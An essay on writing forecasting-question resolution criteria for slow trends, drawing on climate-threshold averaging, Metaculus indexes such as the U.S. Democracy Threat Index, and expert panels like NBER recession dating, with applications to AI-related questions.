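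Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that affect every year alike. The WMO's figures for 2024 and 2025 each have an uncertainty of ±0.13 °C. Much of this comes from doubt about how warm 1850–1900 was, which would be just as large for a 20-year average. RealClimate gives the ±0.13 °C as a 90% range. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that 2024 was actually below 1.5 °C.

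Forecasts for different averaging periods are easy to confuse. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) gives a 91% chance that at least one year from 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, and a 75% chance that the average of those five years will. Neither figure is the chance of crossing 1.5 °C under the IPCC's 20-year rule.

### What the first year above the line does tell us

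The first single year above a warming threshold is still evidence that the 20-year average is reaching it. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) found that the first years above 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C each fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. Climate models showed the same pattern at 1.5 °C unless countries cut emissions very sharply. The researchers concluded that the world had most probably entered the 20-year period that will average 1.5 °C, and Eos, an earth science news magazine, reports their probability as above 99%.

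This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the world could enter that period almost ten years before it crosses the line. If 2024 is the first year of the period, the period runs to 2043 and its midpoint comes at the end of 2033. If 2024 is near the middle, the crossing is happening about now. A question that didn't specify whether it meant entering the period or crossing the line would be impossible to judge.

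Alex Cannon, a Canadian climate scientist, made the stronger claim that the long-term average had probably already crossed 1.5 °C. In climate simulations, the first run of twelve straight months above 1.5 °C usually comes after that crossing, and by June 2024 the real world had had such a run. Thorne and colleagues, including Cannon, reach a different answer by combining several methods. They also point out that both studies assume that the influences on the climate have stayed close to those in the simulations. Cannon noted that the models lacked some recent warming influences, such as the 2020 shipping rules that cut pollution.

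A compromise would be to count the years above 1.5 °C. *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* proposes that three separate years above that level would make it very likely that human-caused warming had reached it, if current policies continue. A single year above 1.5 °C could come up to 12 years before human-caused warming reaches that level. Rules like this are good for updating a forecast, but they make poor resolution criteria because they measure a signal that usually, but not always, accompanies what people want to know.

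### Filling in the missing ten years

Betts and colleagues propose to remove the delay by replacing the ten years that haven't happened yet with a projection:

current level = (average of the last 10 observed years + average of the next 10 projected years) ÷ 2

If, for example, the last ten years averaged 1.25 °C and models project an average of 1.55 °C for the next ten, the current level is the average of the two, 1.40 °C. An error of 0.1 °C in the projection therefore changes the result by only 0.05 °C. The choice of emissions scenario matters even less. Betts and colleagues tried three scenarios and got 1.23, 1.24 and 1.25 °C for 2022, because emissions cuts take longer than a decade to make much difference to temperature.

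They also compared the joined average with other measures:

| Measure | Warming for 2022 | When warming passed 1.0 °C | Delay before anyone could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 1.03 °C | 2011 | 10 years |
| Average of the last 10 years | 1.15 °C | 2012 | 5 years |
| End of a 30-year straight-line trend | 1.23 °C | 2013 | None |
| Estimated human-caused warming | 1.26 °C | 2012 | None |
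| 10 observed years + 10 from a WMO forecast | 1.31 °C | 2011 | None |
| 10 observed years + 10 from UK projections | 1.25 °C | 2014 | None |

A question on whether warming had passed 1.2 °C by the end of 2022 would have resolved No under the first two rows and Yes under the other four. The years for passing 1.0 °C are much closer together, so the choice of measure matters less for dating an old crossing than for deciding whether a recent one has happened.

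A judge who used the joined average to settle a forecasting question would be relying partly on a forecast, and the actual temperatures of the following decade could show that the resolution was wrong. Climate scientists can tolerate this because they can check the method against past temperatures. Forecasters should at least know that they are predicting an estimate that may change.

### The search for an agreed method

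The WMO brought together about ten experts in 2024 to choose a single measure. By March 2025 their preliminary estimates of long-term warming ranged from 1.34 to 1.41 °C. The review by Thorne and colleagues, who include Betts and Hewitt, is the fullest attempt so far.

The paper evaluated how well 71 methods could estimate the eventual 20-year average using only data available at the time. It tested them first on the historical record, including the past crossings of 0.5 °C and 1.0 °C, then on simulated futures with slow and fast warming, and finally on simulated futures with large volcanic eruptions. Simple approaches did badly. An average of the last ten years lags behind current warming, and a single straight line through the whole record misses the recent acceleration. Of the 56 methods that could be run on real temperatures up to 2024, only four put warming above 1.5 °C, and all four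 produce noisy estimates that can rise above a threshold and then fall back below it.

Seven methods for estimating total warming remained. Their combined estimate of long-term warming at the end of 2024 was 1.40 °C, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.58 °C. The paper concludes that the world was unlikely to have crossed 1.5 °C by then.

In simulations with steady or accelerating warming, a version of this combination with more methods came within one year of the true crossing date a little over half the time, and within five years almost always. With random volcanic eruptions, it came within one year about 30% of the time. That figure was lowest, at about 21%, when warming leveled off close to 1.5 °C, because small fluctuations can determine when a nearly flat line crosses a threshold. The same problem can arise for any question whose threshold is near the level where a trend might settle.

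The remaining dispute is over whether to report human-caused warming separately from total warming. Thorne and colleagues want to publish both figures, and they put human-caused warming at 1.34 °C for 2024. POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, gives a more recent estimate of about 1.37 °C. In the public comments on the review, Annika Högner, Verena Kain and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected that the UN climate convention already defines climate change as human-caused, so a second figure would only confuse people. Thorne and colleagues had already argued in the review that floods and heatwaves depend on the actual temperature, whatever its cause.

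Both positions have merit, but the answer to a question about total warming depends partly on volcanic eruptions. A large eruption cools the planet for a few years without slowing human-caused warming. In one set of 60 simulations that differed in their volcanic eruptions, total warming crossed 1.5 °C as early as 2027 and as late as 2052.

In July 2026 two anonymous referees recommended only minor changes to the review. The WMO is considering how to run the method as a regular service. Scientists can't settle what the treaty means, but Thorne and colleagues suggest that the countries in the Paris Agreement could clarify the baseline and the measure through a joint decision, as they have for other parts of the treaty.

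### When the past changes

Estimates of warming in 2024 still range from 1.45 to 1.65 °C across four datasets that go back to 1850. The datasets use different raw data and different methods of filling gaps in the map, and they differ most for the nineteenth century. At the current rate of about 0.27 °C per decade, the 0.2 °C spread equals more than seven years of warming.

The figures also change after publication. RealClimate calculates that updates to the records had lowered the WMO's average for 2024 from 1.55 to 1.54 °C by the end of 2025. A different but equally reasonable way of tying the records to the baseline gives 1.58 °C. These differences are scientifically unimportant, but the revision would have changed the answer to a question asking whether 2024 had reached 1.55 °C from yes to no.

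Larger revisions happen too. Between its reports of 2013 and 2021, the IPCC raised its estimate of warming from 1880 to 2012 by about 0.1 °C because scientists had corrected old measurements and accounted better for regions with few thermometers. That revision alone put the world almost four years closer to the threshold. Thorne and colleagues describe two ways to read the treaty. One uses the best current science, so each revision changes how close the world is to 1.5 °C. The other fixes the limit at what scientists understood 1.5 °C to mean in 2015. The treaty doesn't specify which reading applies, so anyone writing a forecasting question about the threshold has to choose one.

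Some of the review's proposals would work well as resolution criteria. A dataset qualifies only if it is free to use, a peer-reviewed paper describes it, its makers correct for known biases, and the previous year's figure is published by 31 January. The estimate of early warming stays fixed until a specific trigger, such as a new dataset that differs from it by more than 0.05 °C or five years without an update. The review also groups related datasets before averaging, because four of the long records use the same sea temperature measurements, and counting each record separately would give those measurements too much weight. For AI questions, three reports that draw on the same survey would likewise count as one source.

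Moving the baseline forward would help even more. If everyone agreed to treat the warming from 1850–1900 to 1981–2010 as exactly 0.7 °C, the range for the end of 2024 would shrink from 1.23–1.58 °C to 1.32–1.41 °C. The measurements would be the same, but the range would no longer include uncertainty about the nineteenth-century climate. However, the official number might no longer match the best estimate of warming since 1850–1900.

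### The choices a question writer has to make

The same disputes arise with any threshold on a slow trend. For example, a welfare agency might report each year the share of its benefit decisions that an AI system issued without a human reading the file. Forecasters might be asked whether that share will rise by at least 20 percentage points.

| Choice | Climate convention | Draft wording for the agency |
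|---|---|---|
| Window | 20 years | The average of 2031, 2032 and 2033, with equal weights |
| Baseline | 1850–1900 | The average of 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Dataset | Several records, with no official list | The main table of the agency's annual statistical report |
| First or revised value | The treaty doesn't specify | All six yearly figures come from the first edition that covers 2033. Later corrections don't count. |
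| Crossing date | The middle of the 20 years | Not needed for a yes/no question. A "when" question would use the middle year of the first three-year window to cross. |
| Reversal | No official rule | A fall after 2033 doesn't change a Yes. A separate question asks about the level in 2038. |

Many question writers would get the row on revisions wrong by freezing the baseline at its first published value so that forecasters know the exact target. Suppose the agency starts counting automatic renewals in 2031, which raises the figures for every year and moves the baseline from 30% to 45%. If the share then reaches 52%, a judge using the frozen baseline sees a rise of 22 points and resolves Yes, although the rise on a consistent count is only 7 points. Taking all six figures from one edition avoids this error, but forecasters then have to accept that the baseline may move while the question is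 open. The draft would also need a fallback in case the agency stopped publishing the figures.

People who write forecasting questions usually give too little thought to whether a trend might reverse after crossing a threshold. "Will the share exceed 50% by 2035?" could mean that it exceeds 50% at any time up to 2035, that it is above 50% in 2035, or that it rises above 50% and stays there. The first reading is the most sensitive to noise. The last needs a stated period, such as three consecutive years. Climate scientists have begun to study overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5 °C and later falls back, and Thorne and colleagues say that much the same methods could track the decline. Those methods would show when the temperature had fallen back, but not whether the damage had been undone.

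### Where AI questions can't follow the precedent

Global temperature is a single physical quantity, so everyone knows roughly what a perfect measurement of it would be, even though the datasets differ on its value. Human influence doesn't correspond to a single quantity, and its proposed indicators don't share a unit. Averaging can remove random swings around a true value, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what to measure.

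The records of AI harms are also too short. Climate scientists could test their methods on two earlier crossings because they had more than a century of data. Sharma and colleagues' measurements of disempowerment in AI conversations came from one week in December 2025. If Anthropic repeated them every year, the first 20-year average would not be available until the end of 2044. No one has a full record of an AI trend crossing a threshold, so no one can test which methods give false alarms and which detect a crossing too late.

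A 20-year window would be a mistake anyway if the change is fast. If the welfare agency automated 10% of its decisions each year through 2027 and the share then rose by ten percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in 2035. The average over the 20 years ending in 2035 would be 28%, compared with 70% over the last five years and 80% over the last three. Climate scientists chose a long window because natural swings are large compared with a year's warming. For AI trends that move quickly and fluctuate little, two or three years may be enough.

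Joining observed and projected years is the remedy that most clearly fails for AI. It works for temperature because well-tested models broadly agree about the next decade. Forecasts about AI do not agree, and the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's study differed by 405 years. If the agency's share had averaged 20% over the past ten years, and one model projected an average of 30% for the next ten while another projected 90%, the joined average would be 25% or 55%, and the choice of model would decide how a question with a 50% threshold resolved.

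Using a projection would also be circular, since it would probably come from the same sort of people who were forecasting the question. Question writers are better off using only observed years and accepting a short delay. A three-year average describes its middle year, so it runs about a year behind, plus however long the agency takes to publish.

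## Combining many questions into one index

A three-year average can settle a question about one agency's benefit decisions. But if people were losing influence over institutions in general, the signs would appear in courts, companies, newsrooms and elections at different times, and no single data series would cover them all. An index combines these signs into one number.

Metaculus began building indexes because the questions people care about most are often the hardest to define. One example is whether the world will be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). For each index, Metaculus asks forecasters a set of smaller questions with checkable answers and combines their forecasts. It has three indexes so far: the AGI Readiness Index, with eight questions; the AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions on how quickly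 society will take up AI through 2030; and the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, with about 40 questions.

### From a vague worry to a number

Building an index starts with choosing its components. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes one way to do this, which influenced Metaculus. The method is to break a broad issue into the "drivers" that push it one way or another and find "signals", the specific events or metrics that forecasters can predict. Analysts then combine the forecasts into a dashboard, a report or an index.

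Metaculus used a quicker method for the readiness index. At The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024, it asked workshop participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to name three questions they would put to an oracle about the world just before. Participants had reason to avoid questions with obvious answers and pairs of questions that would always have the same answer, because either would waste one of their three questions. They criticised each other's proposals, and then each distributed ten points among them. Eight questions scored highest. Those tied for first place were about legislation requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, undergo outside audits and be transparent, and about a public list of AI safety incidents. Metaculus also planned a question on a global treaty to share the benefits of AI.

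The points became weights, which are judgements about how much each answer matters. Metaculus lets an index's author calculate weights from how informative each question is, but also accepts weights that are completely "vibes-based".

Each component also needs a direction, since a Yes can be good or bad news. The readiness index runs from −100 to 100. Let p be the probability of Yes and w the weight, and let d be +1 if Yes is good news and −1 if it's bad. A formula that fits Metaculus's description is

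index = 100 × (sum of w × d × (2p − 1)) ÷ (sum of w)

Suppose an auditing law has weight 3 and a 60% chance, a public incident list has weight 3 and a 40% chance, and the theft of a leading AI model has weight 2 and a 30% chance. The first two contribute 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel. The theft contributes 2 × (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.8, because it would be bad and probably won't happen. Dividing by the total weight of 8 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of +10. Forgetting to reverse the sign for the theft would give −10 instead.

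Components that are numbers need rescaling before they can join yes/no questions. For example, Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), which came from its AI Diffusion community, is about the share who will call their deployment "mature" in 2029. The usual method is

rescaled value = (value − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

An answer of 30% becomes 0.30 if the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%, but 0.60 if the ceiling is 50%. With the lower ceiling, each extra percentage point moves the index twice as far, so the ceiling acts as a second weight that is easy to set without noticing.

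### Two worlds with the same average

Metaculus averages an index's components, which lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one elsewhere. For example, an index of human influence with four equally weighted components, each scored from 0 (none) to 1 (full), would be 0.75 if people had full influence in three areas and none in the fourth.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the economy | 0.6 | 0.8 |
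| Influence through the courts | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Influence over the news | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Influence through elections | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| **Minimum** | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In World B, elections have almost stopped mattering, but the average doesn't reflect this. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, falls by about a quarter. The minimum rule uses only the worst score.

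The choice depends on whether strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. If people who have lost their say in elections can still protect themselves through the courts, the average is reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect lost influence in one system to spread to the others. On their account, World B is in much more danger than World A, and an index should reflect that.

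Neither the geometric mean nor the minimum works well with yes/no questions. Once these have resolved, every component is either 0 or 1, so a single 0 makes the whole index 0. After one bad event, further bad events couldn't lower the index.

The average also has the advantage that its expected value equals the average of the questions' expected values, so forecasts can stand in for outcomes while the questions are open. This fails for the other rules. For example, if two independent questions are each forecast at 50%, the geometric mean of the forecasts is 50%. But the geometric mean of the outcomes will be 1 if both questions resolve Yes and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 25%. An author who wants to penalise collapse in one area may do better to keep the average and publish the worst component beside it.

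### Why an expected value doesn't give the odds

Even when an index is a plain average, it doesn't show how its components move together. For example, the average of ten questions, each with a 50% chance of Yes, doesn't show whether they tend to resolve the same way.

| How the questions are related | Expected index | Chance of eight or more Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50% | 5.5% |
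| Two independent groups of five, with all answers in a group the same | 50% | 25% |
| All ten answers the same | 50% | 50% |

If the questions are independent, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight Yes answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, for a total of 56, or 5.5%. If the questions all move together, the only two patterns are ten Yes answers and ten No answers.

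The expected value of an index doesn't determine the probability that it crosses a threshold, because correlation between the questions can raise or lower that probability. For ten questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes, the chance of at least three Yes answers is 94.5% if the questions are independent, but only 50% if they all resolve the same way.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this. If n questions have equal weights, the same probability p and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the final index is

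p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With ρ = 0, the variance shrinks toward zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many questions the author adds. This matters for gradual disempowerment because the feared outcome is one in which many things go wrong for the same reason. An index whose components all depend on one cause can look stable near 50% even though it is likely to end up near 0% or 100%.

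### The U.S. Democracy Threat Index

The most developed of the three indexes is about democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have monitored American democracy since 2017, wrote its questions. Each is about whether a specific event will occur within a two-year period, such as the Justice Department charging journalists under the Espionage Act. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), the index's value is the average probability across all 39 questions. A higher value means a greater predicted threat.

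Other sources give different counts. Bright Line Watch lists a fortieth question, on how its experts will rate American democracy, but marks it as outside the index. Metaculus includes it in a total of 40. Scott Alexander gives the number as 153 in *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, probably because he counted dated versions separately. Metaculus has answers or forecasts for four two-year periods from 2021 to 2028, and 39 questions over four periods would make 156. A few of those versions wouldn't exist, since there is no presidential election to lose in 2021–22 or 2025–26.

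The expected value for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and had fallen to 39% by mid-2026. For 2025–26, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 tracked events had occurred by August. The final value for that period will therefore be at least about 30%, unless Metaculus reverses some of those answers.

With equal weights, each question is worth about 2.6 points, so the fall from 47% to 39% is about as large as three questions going from a certain Yes to a certain No. Equal weights also mean that suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, counts as much as altering or delaying an economic statistic. Yet in a survey for Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025), 96% of political scientists called suspending habeas corpus an extraordinary or serious threat, and fewer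 than half said so of altering or delaying a statistic. Bright Line Watch could have used these ratings as weights, but the index would then have depended more on its experts' opinions.

The index appeals to Alexander in large part because it avoids that dependence. He wanted a check on his reasoning about Donald Trump that a sceptic might accept, and he thought democracy scores based on expert opinion wouldn't persuade one. Anyone can see the index's questions and forecast on them. He also likes that most of the questions are plainly about democracy, rather than about whether governments adopt the author's favourite policies.

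His strongest argument is that forecasts can show a risk rising before the event happens. The events people fear most, such as cancelled elections, either happen or don't, so a record of past events would show nothing until it was too late. Forecasts can distinguish a 10% chance of cancellation from a 50% chance before any election is cancelled. This is an advantage for measuring any slow harm that might end in a sudden one.

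### Reading a change in the index

Alexander thinks the index's fall from mid-December 2025 makes sense in retrospect, because special elections in November had gone smoothly and a grand jury had declined to indict Letitia James, an opponent of Trump. But the fall also began within days of 12 December, when Metaculus started counting forecasts toward a new $10,000 prize pool. The prizes may have attracted new forecasters or made existing ones more careful, and either could have lowered the index without any improvement in democracy.

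An index for a period already under way can fall just because time passes. For example, if an event has a steady risk that adds up to 30% over two years and it hasn't happened after one year, the chance for the remaining year is 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. Bright Line Watch found that forecasts for 2025–26 drifted down during 2026 partly for this reason, and that most were fairly stable after it adjusted for the shorter time remaining. The passage of time can't explain the December fall in the 2027–28 forecasts, since that period hadn't begun.

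For some component questions, it is also debatable whether a Yes should raise or lower the index. One such question is whether a federal court will hold part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling. A Yes raises the threat index because it means officials disobeyed a court. But the answer would be No if judges had become too frightened to punish officials.

Others record attempts, whether or not they succeed. Bright Line Watch asked experts to suppose that the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure in 2027–28. On average, they gave a 79% chance that charges would follow and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. The index would rise by the same amount whether or not a conviction followed. Counting attempts is defensible because a failed prosecution can still intimidate people, but the resulting index doesn't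 measure the probability of lasting damage to democracy.

### Who picks the questions?

Alexander mainly worries that biased authors could shape the result before anyone forecasts. His example is a question about whether companies that spend money on groups or cryptocurrencies linked to the president will get government benefits. So far, he says, only Republicans have used memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) this way. Leaving them out would have made the question better at detecting Democratic corruption. Including them is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the authors searched equally hard for ways Democrats might be corrupt.

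A forum user called Larks made the accusation more bluntly in the comments on Metaculus's announcement, describing the authors as left-wing academics who had listed what they thought Trump's administration might do. Metaculus agreed to reconsider calling Bright Line Watch "nonpartisan" but defended the group's record, noting that it had harshly criticised the Biden administration, that outlets including Fox and Reason had cited its work, and that in Trump's first term its experts had rated American democracy less harshly than the public did. This is decent evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show that the 39 questions are balanced, since fair-minded people also find it easier to think of abuses they have recently read about.

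Backfilling, which means applying new questions to old years, makes the problem worse. Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025, and the values for 2021–22 and 2023–24 come from checking which of the events had happened then. Suppose two governments are equally abusive in different ways, and each commits half of the abuses typical of it and a tenth of those typical of the other. While the second government is in power, someone writes 15 questions about its typical abuses and 5 about the first government's. The second government scores (15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 20 = 40% and the first scores (5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1) ÷ 20 = 20%, so the threat seems to have doubled even though the governments are equally abusive.

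Alexander therefore finds it hard to conclude anything from the backfilled history. Larks also disputed the backfilled No for the Biden years on whether Justice Department leaders overrode normal procedures to protect the president's family. Larks thought the plea deal offered to Biden's son should have made it a Yes.

Comparisons between 2025–26 and 2027–28 are safer because the authors had to write the questions before they knew most of the answers. Alexander expects the index to improve with age because the authors couldn't have tailored a 2025 list to the politics of 2035, though this holds only if nobody changes the list. But a fixed list also goes out of date, and politicians can find ways around it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten cited Ekrem Imamoglu, a rival of Turkey's president, who lost his eligibility to run when his university revoked his diploma. A question about officials removing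 candidates from the ballot could easily miss that. Alexander wants a published policy on adding questions, which would at least stop authors from improvising. The old list should keep running beside any new one, so that readers can tell whether the index changed because of events or because of the new questions.

### Could a crowd push the number around?

Alexander also asked what would happen if a hundred Democrats joined Metaculus and gave the most pessimistic answer to every question. Metaculus told him that its security was good and that medians resist this kind of attack better than means.

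The second claim is true up to a point. One question in the index, on whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election, had 86 forecasters and a forecast of 3.5%. Suppose all 86 had said 3.5% and 20 attackers then said 99%. The mean would jump to about 21.5%, while the median would stay at 3.5%. But 100 attackers would outnumber the original forecasters and move the median to 99%. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so somewhat fewer attackers could have the same effect.

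Alexander points out that the index's best protection at present is that few people care enough about it to attack it. He would prefer a real prediction market, where others could easily profit by betting against anyone who pushed a price too high. Since that isn't available for the whole index, he suggests copying some of its questions to the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi as a check. One component already depends on those sites, because it resolves according to their odds that a twice-elected former president will win another nomination. A rich enough attacker could try to change how it resolves by buying those bets.

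### Mistakes in the components

An index with dozens of questions will usually contain a few that go wrong. Metaculus annulled a question on whether regulators would approve a $5 billion merger after a related payment, because the criteria got the regulators' roles wrong and required information that wasn't public. It also wrongly resolved a question on military deployments in American cities as Yes, then annulled and relaunched it.

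Two other events had already happened while Metaculus forecasters were still giving them probabilities of 7% and 13%. A recently retired vice admiral had filed to run for Congress, and a company had won a large government contract after donations to a group linked to Trump. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, found the evidence, and FutureSearch flagged both events. Correcting the two forecasts to 100% would raise the average of the 37 questions by (0.93 + 0.87) ÷ 37, or almost 5 percentage points, which is more than half the size of the fall that Alexander tried to explain with political news.

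Disputes over wording may matter as much as missed events. Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance that any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Preseen gave 98%, mostly because they disagreed about whether something that had already happened should count. Much of the apparent disagreement about the state of democracy was about the resolution criteria. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 across the questions for 2025–26, but 0.88 for 2027–28, when no past event could count.

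### Writing a question on an index threshold

When Metaculus annuls a component, a question about the index still needs a final number. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted components and the threshold is 75%. Seven resolve Yes, two resolve No, and Metaculus annuls the tenth. If the judge leaves it out, the index is 7 ÷ 9 = 78% and the question resolves Yes. If the judge counts it as a No, the index is 70% and the question resolves No. If the judge counts the annulled component at its last forecast probability, the question resolves Yes only if that probability was above 50%.

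Leaving the component out is usually best, because this avoids treating a badly written question as evidence about the world. The number of components left out should be limited, though, since an index that has lost a third of them measures something else. A draft for the Democracy Threat Index might read as follows.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the U.S. Democracy Threat Index for 2027–28 finish at 50% or higher? |
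| Components | The yes/no questions in the index on 1 January 2027, as worded on that date. Later additions don't count. |
| Calculation | The number of Yes answers divided by the number of Yes and No answers, without rounding. |
| Annulled or ambiguous components | The judge leaves them out, and the rest keep equal weights. If more than four drop out, this question is annulled. |
| Relaunched components | A corrected version replaces the original only if Metaculus launches it before 1 January 2028 and it covers the whole two-year period. |
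| Corrections | The judge uses the answers shown on 30 June 2029. Later changes don't count. |
| Fallback | If Metaculus stops resolving the components, Bright Line Watch applies the same criteria. If it declines, this question is annulled. |

The six months between the end of 2028 and the final count leave time to find missed events like the admiral's candidacy. A judge can also test whether annulments matter by calculating the index twice, once counting every annulled component as Yes and once as No. If both results fall on the same side of 50%, the rule for annulments doesn't affect the outcome.

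The chance that this question resolves Yes depends on how correlated the components are, as well as on the expected index of 39%. Suppose the index ends up with 38 components and, for simplicity, each has a 39% chance of resolving Yes. The question needs 19 of them to do so. If the components are independent, the chance of that is about 11%. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair, it rises to about a third. Many of the components depend on the same president and Justice Department, so they are unlikely to be independent.

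Forecasters therefore need to forecast the final index directly. Metaculus has used both yes/no and numeric questions for another democracy index, the Economist's. Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* is a yes/no question with a deadline of 2040, while Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) is a numeric question about the score for 2026. The numeric form is generally better because forecasters can spread their probability over the possible scores, as Metaculus' *FAQ* explains, and anyone can then read off the chance of crossing any threshold.

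## Asking a panel to judge afterwards

The Democracy Threat Index is ultimately a count of Yes and No answers, so the method only suits harms that someone can break down into checkable events. It doesn't suit a question such as whether ministers still control their government's budget, because the answer depends on what would have happened if they had wanted a different budget, and no list of events fully settles that. The alternative is panel-judged resolution, in which chosen judges give a verdict after the deadline.

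One early attempt was a standing council of AI researchers who volunteered to settle hard questions for any forecasting project. Its organisers imagined someone predicting in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman level at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. The methods of 2020 could very probably have done it, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so the prediction, read literally, failed. A council could rule on whether the methods would have been good enough, which is what the forecaster meant to predict.

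Some studies use a hypothetical panel. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a survey about AI speeding up AI research, which measured progress by the economic value that a hypothetical panel of experts would assign to different models. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A hypothetical panel can make a question clearer, but it can't resolve the question because nobody has agreed to serve on it.

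### Setting up the panel

If a platform wants to ask whether a named country's ministers will have lost control of the national budget to AI systems by 2032, it has to make six choices before anyone forecasts.

| Choice | Draft for the budget panel |
|---|---|
| Question put to the judges | "If ministers had wanted to move 5% of spending between departments in the 2032 budget, could they have done it?" |
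| Judges | Three former budget officials, three auditors and three political scientists, all named before the question opens |
| Date of the vote | March 2033 |
| Evidence | One file for all nine, with the budget papers, the audit office's report and interviews with ministers and officials |
| Decision rule | The forecasting question resolves Yes if at least six judges answer that ministers could not have done it. Otherwise No. |
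| Replacement | One named reserve from each profession. If fewer than nine judges can vote, the question is annulled. |

The judges' question is narrower than the one forecasters care about. If the platform asked whether ministers had "lost control", one judge might consider the ministers' legal powers and another how often they overrule the system. With the 5% test, all nine judges look for the same thing, though the test would miss a government that could still move money but no longer understood the effects of its spending.

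The panel's decision rule can change the forecast even when the facts about the government stay the same. Suppose each of nine judges has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. A simple majority would then be right about 90% of the time. Requiring six votes for a Yes cuts the chance of a false alarm from about 10% to 2.5%, but raises the chance of missing a real loss of control from about 10% to 27%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a real loss should therefore put the chance of a Yes at about 34% under the majority rule and 24% under the six-vote rule.

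### How economists date recessions

A panel of this kind has dated American recessions since 1978, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, gave the job to a Business Cycle Dating Committee. NBER had published its first dates in 1929. The committee picks the months in which economic activity peaked and reached bottom. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

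The committee therefore looks at depth, diffusion and duration. A decline has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The downturn of 2020 lasted only two months, for example, but it was so deep and widespread that the committee called it a recession. The committee has no fixed weights for the data either, but NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* names employment and personal income (after inflation and without government transfers) as the two measures it has weighted most in recent decades.

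The committee waits until it is confident that a turning point has occurred and that later revisions to the data won't force it to change the date.

| Recession | Months until the committee announced the start | Months until it announced the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 | 12 |
| 1981–82 | 6 | 8 |
| 1990–91 | 9 | 21 |
| 2001 | 8 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | 12 | 15 |
| 2020 | 4 | 15 |

In 1991 and 2020, the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun. A forecasting question about whether a recession will start by the end of 2027 should therefore stay open for at least another year. The committee announces peaks and troughs, but it doesn't announce that a year has passed without a recession, so the criteria also have to set a date by which the question resolves No if the committee hasn't announced one.

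Most other advanced countries use a simpler rule, under which two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession. The result can change whenever GDP figures are revised, though the economist Jeffrey Frankel grants in the Belfer Center's *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (2020) that the rule looks more objective than leaving the decision to a committee of unelected professors. Britain's figures showed a recession in 2011–12 until statisticians revised them in 2013, so politicians and researchers who had mentioned the recession in good faith turned out to be wrong.

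The same thing happened in the United States. In 2022 the government reported that GDP had fallen for two quarters in a row, and some commentators declared a recession. The committee didn't declare one, and Frankel (2024) points out in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022* that employment and industrial production were still growing. Two years later, Axios (2024) reported that the second-quarter estimate had been revised from a 0.6% fall to a 0.3% rise, both at annual rates. Someone who had forecast a 10% chance of a recession under the two-quarter rule would have had a Brier score of 0.81 on the early figures and 0.01 on the revised ones.

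The mechanical rule can also be slower than the committee. When the committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, official GDP for the first two quarters of 2008 was still higher than at the end of 2007. Frankel calculates that a committee bound by the two-quarter rule would have had to wait another year and a half for the GDP figures to be revised enough to meet it. The rule would also have missed the 2001 recession, because GDP fell in two quarters that year but not consecutively.

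### The dates stayed put, but the standard moved

Since 1978 the committee has never changed a date it had announced. This record is better than that of the GDP figures, and it is the main reason to think a panel can settle a vague question in a way people accept. But the committee's methods have changed considerably.

Romer and Romer (2019), who were both members of the committee, trace these changes in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*. NBER researchers based the dates before 1929 on written accounts of business conditions and on a few indexes, typically measured against a trend, which tends to make recessions start earlier and end later. After the war, researchers used a mixture of data that included figures not adjusted for inflation, and relied heavily on unemployment. The modern committee dropped both practices. Romer and Romer conclude that the NBER should either rework the dates before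 the Great Depression or present them as a separate series.

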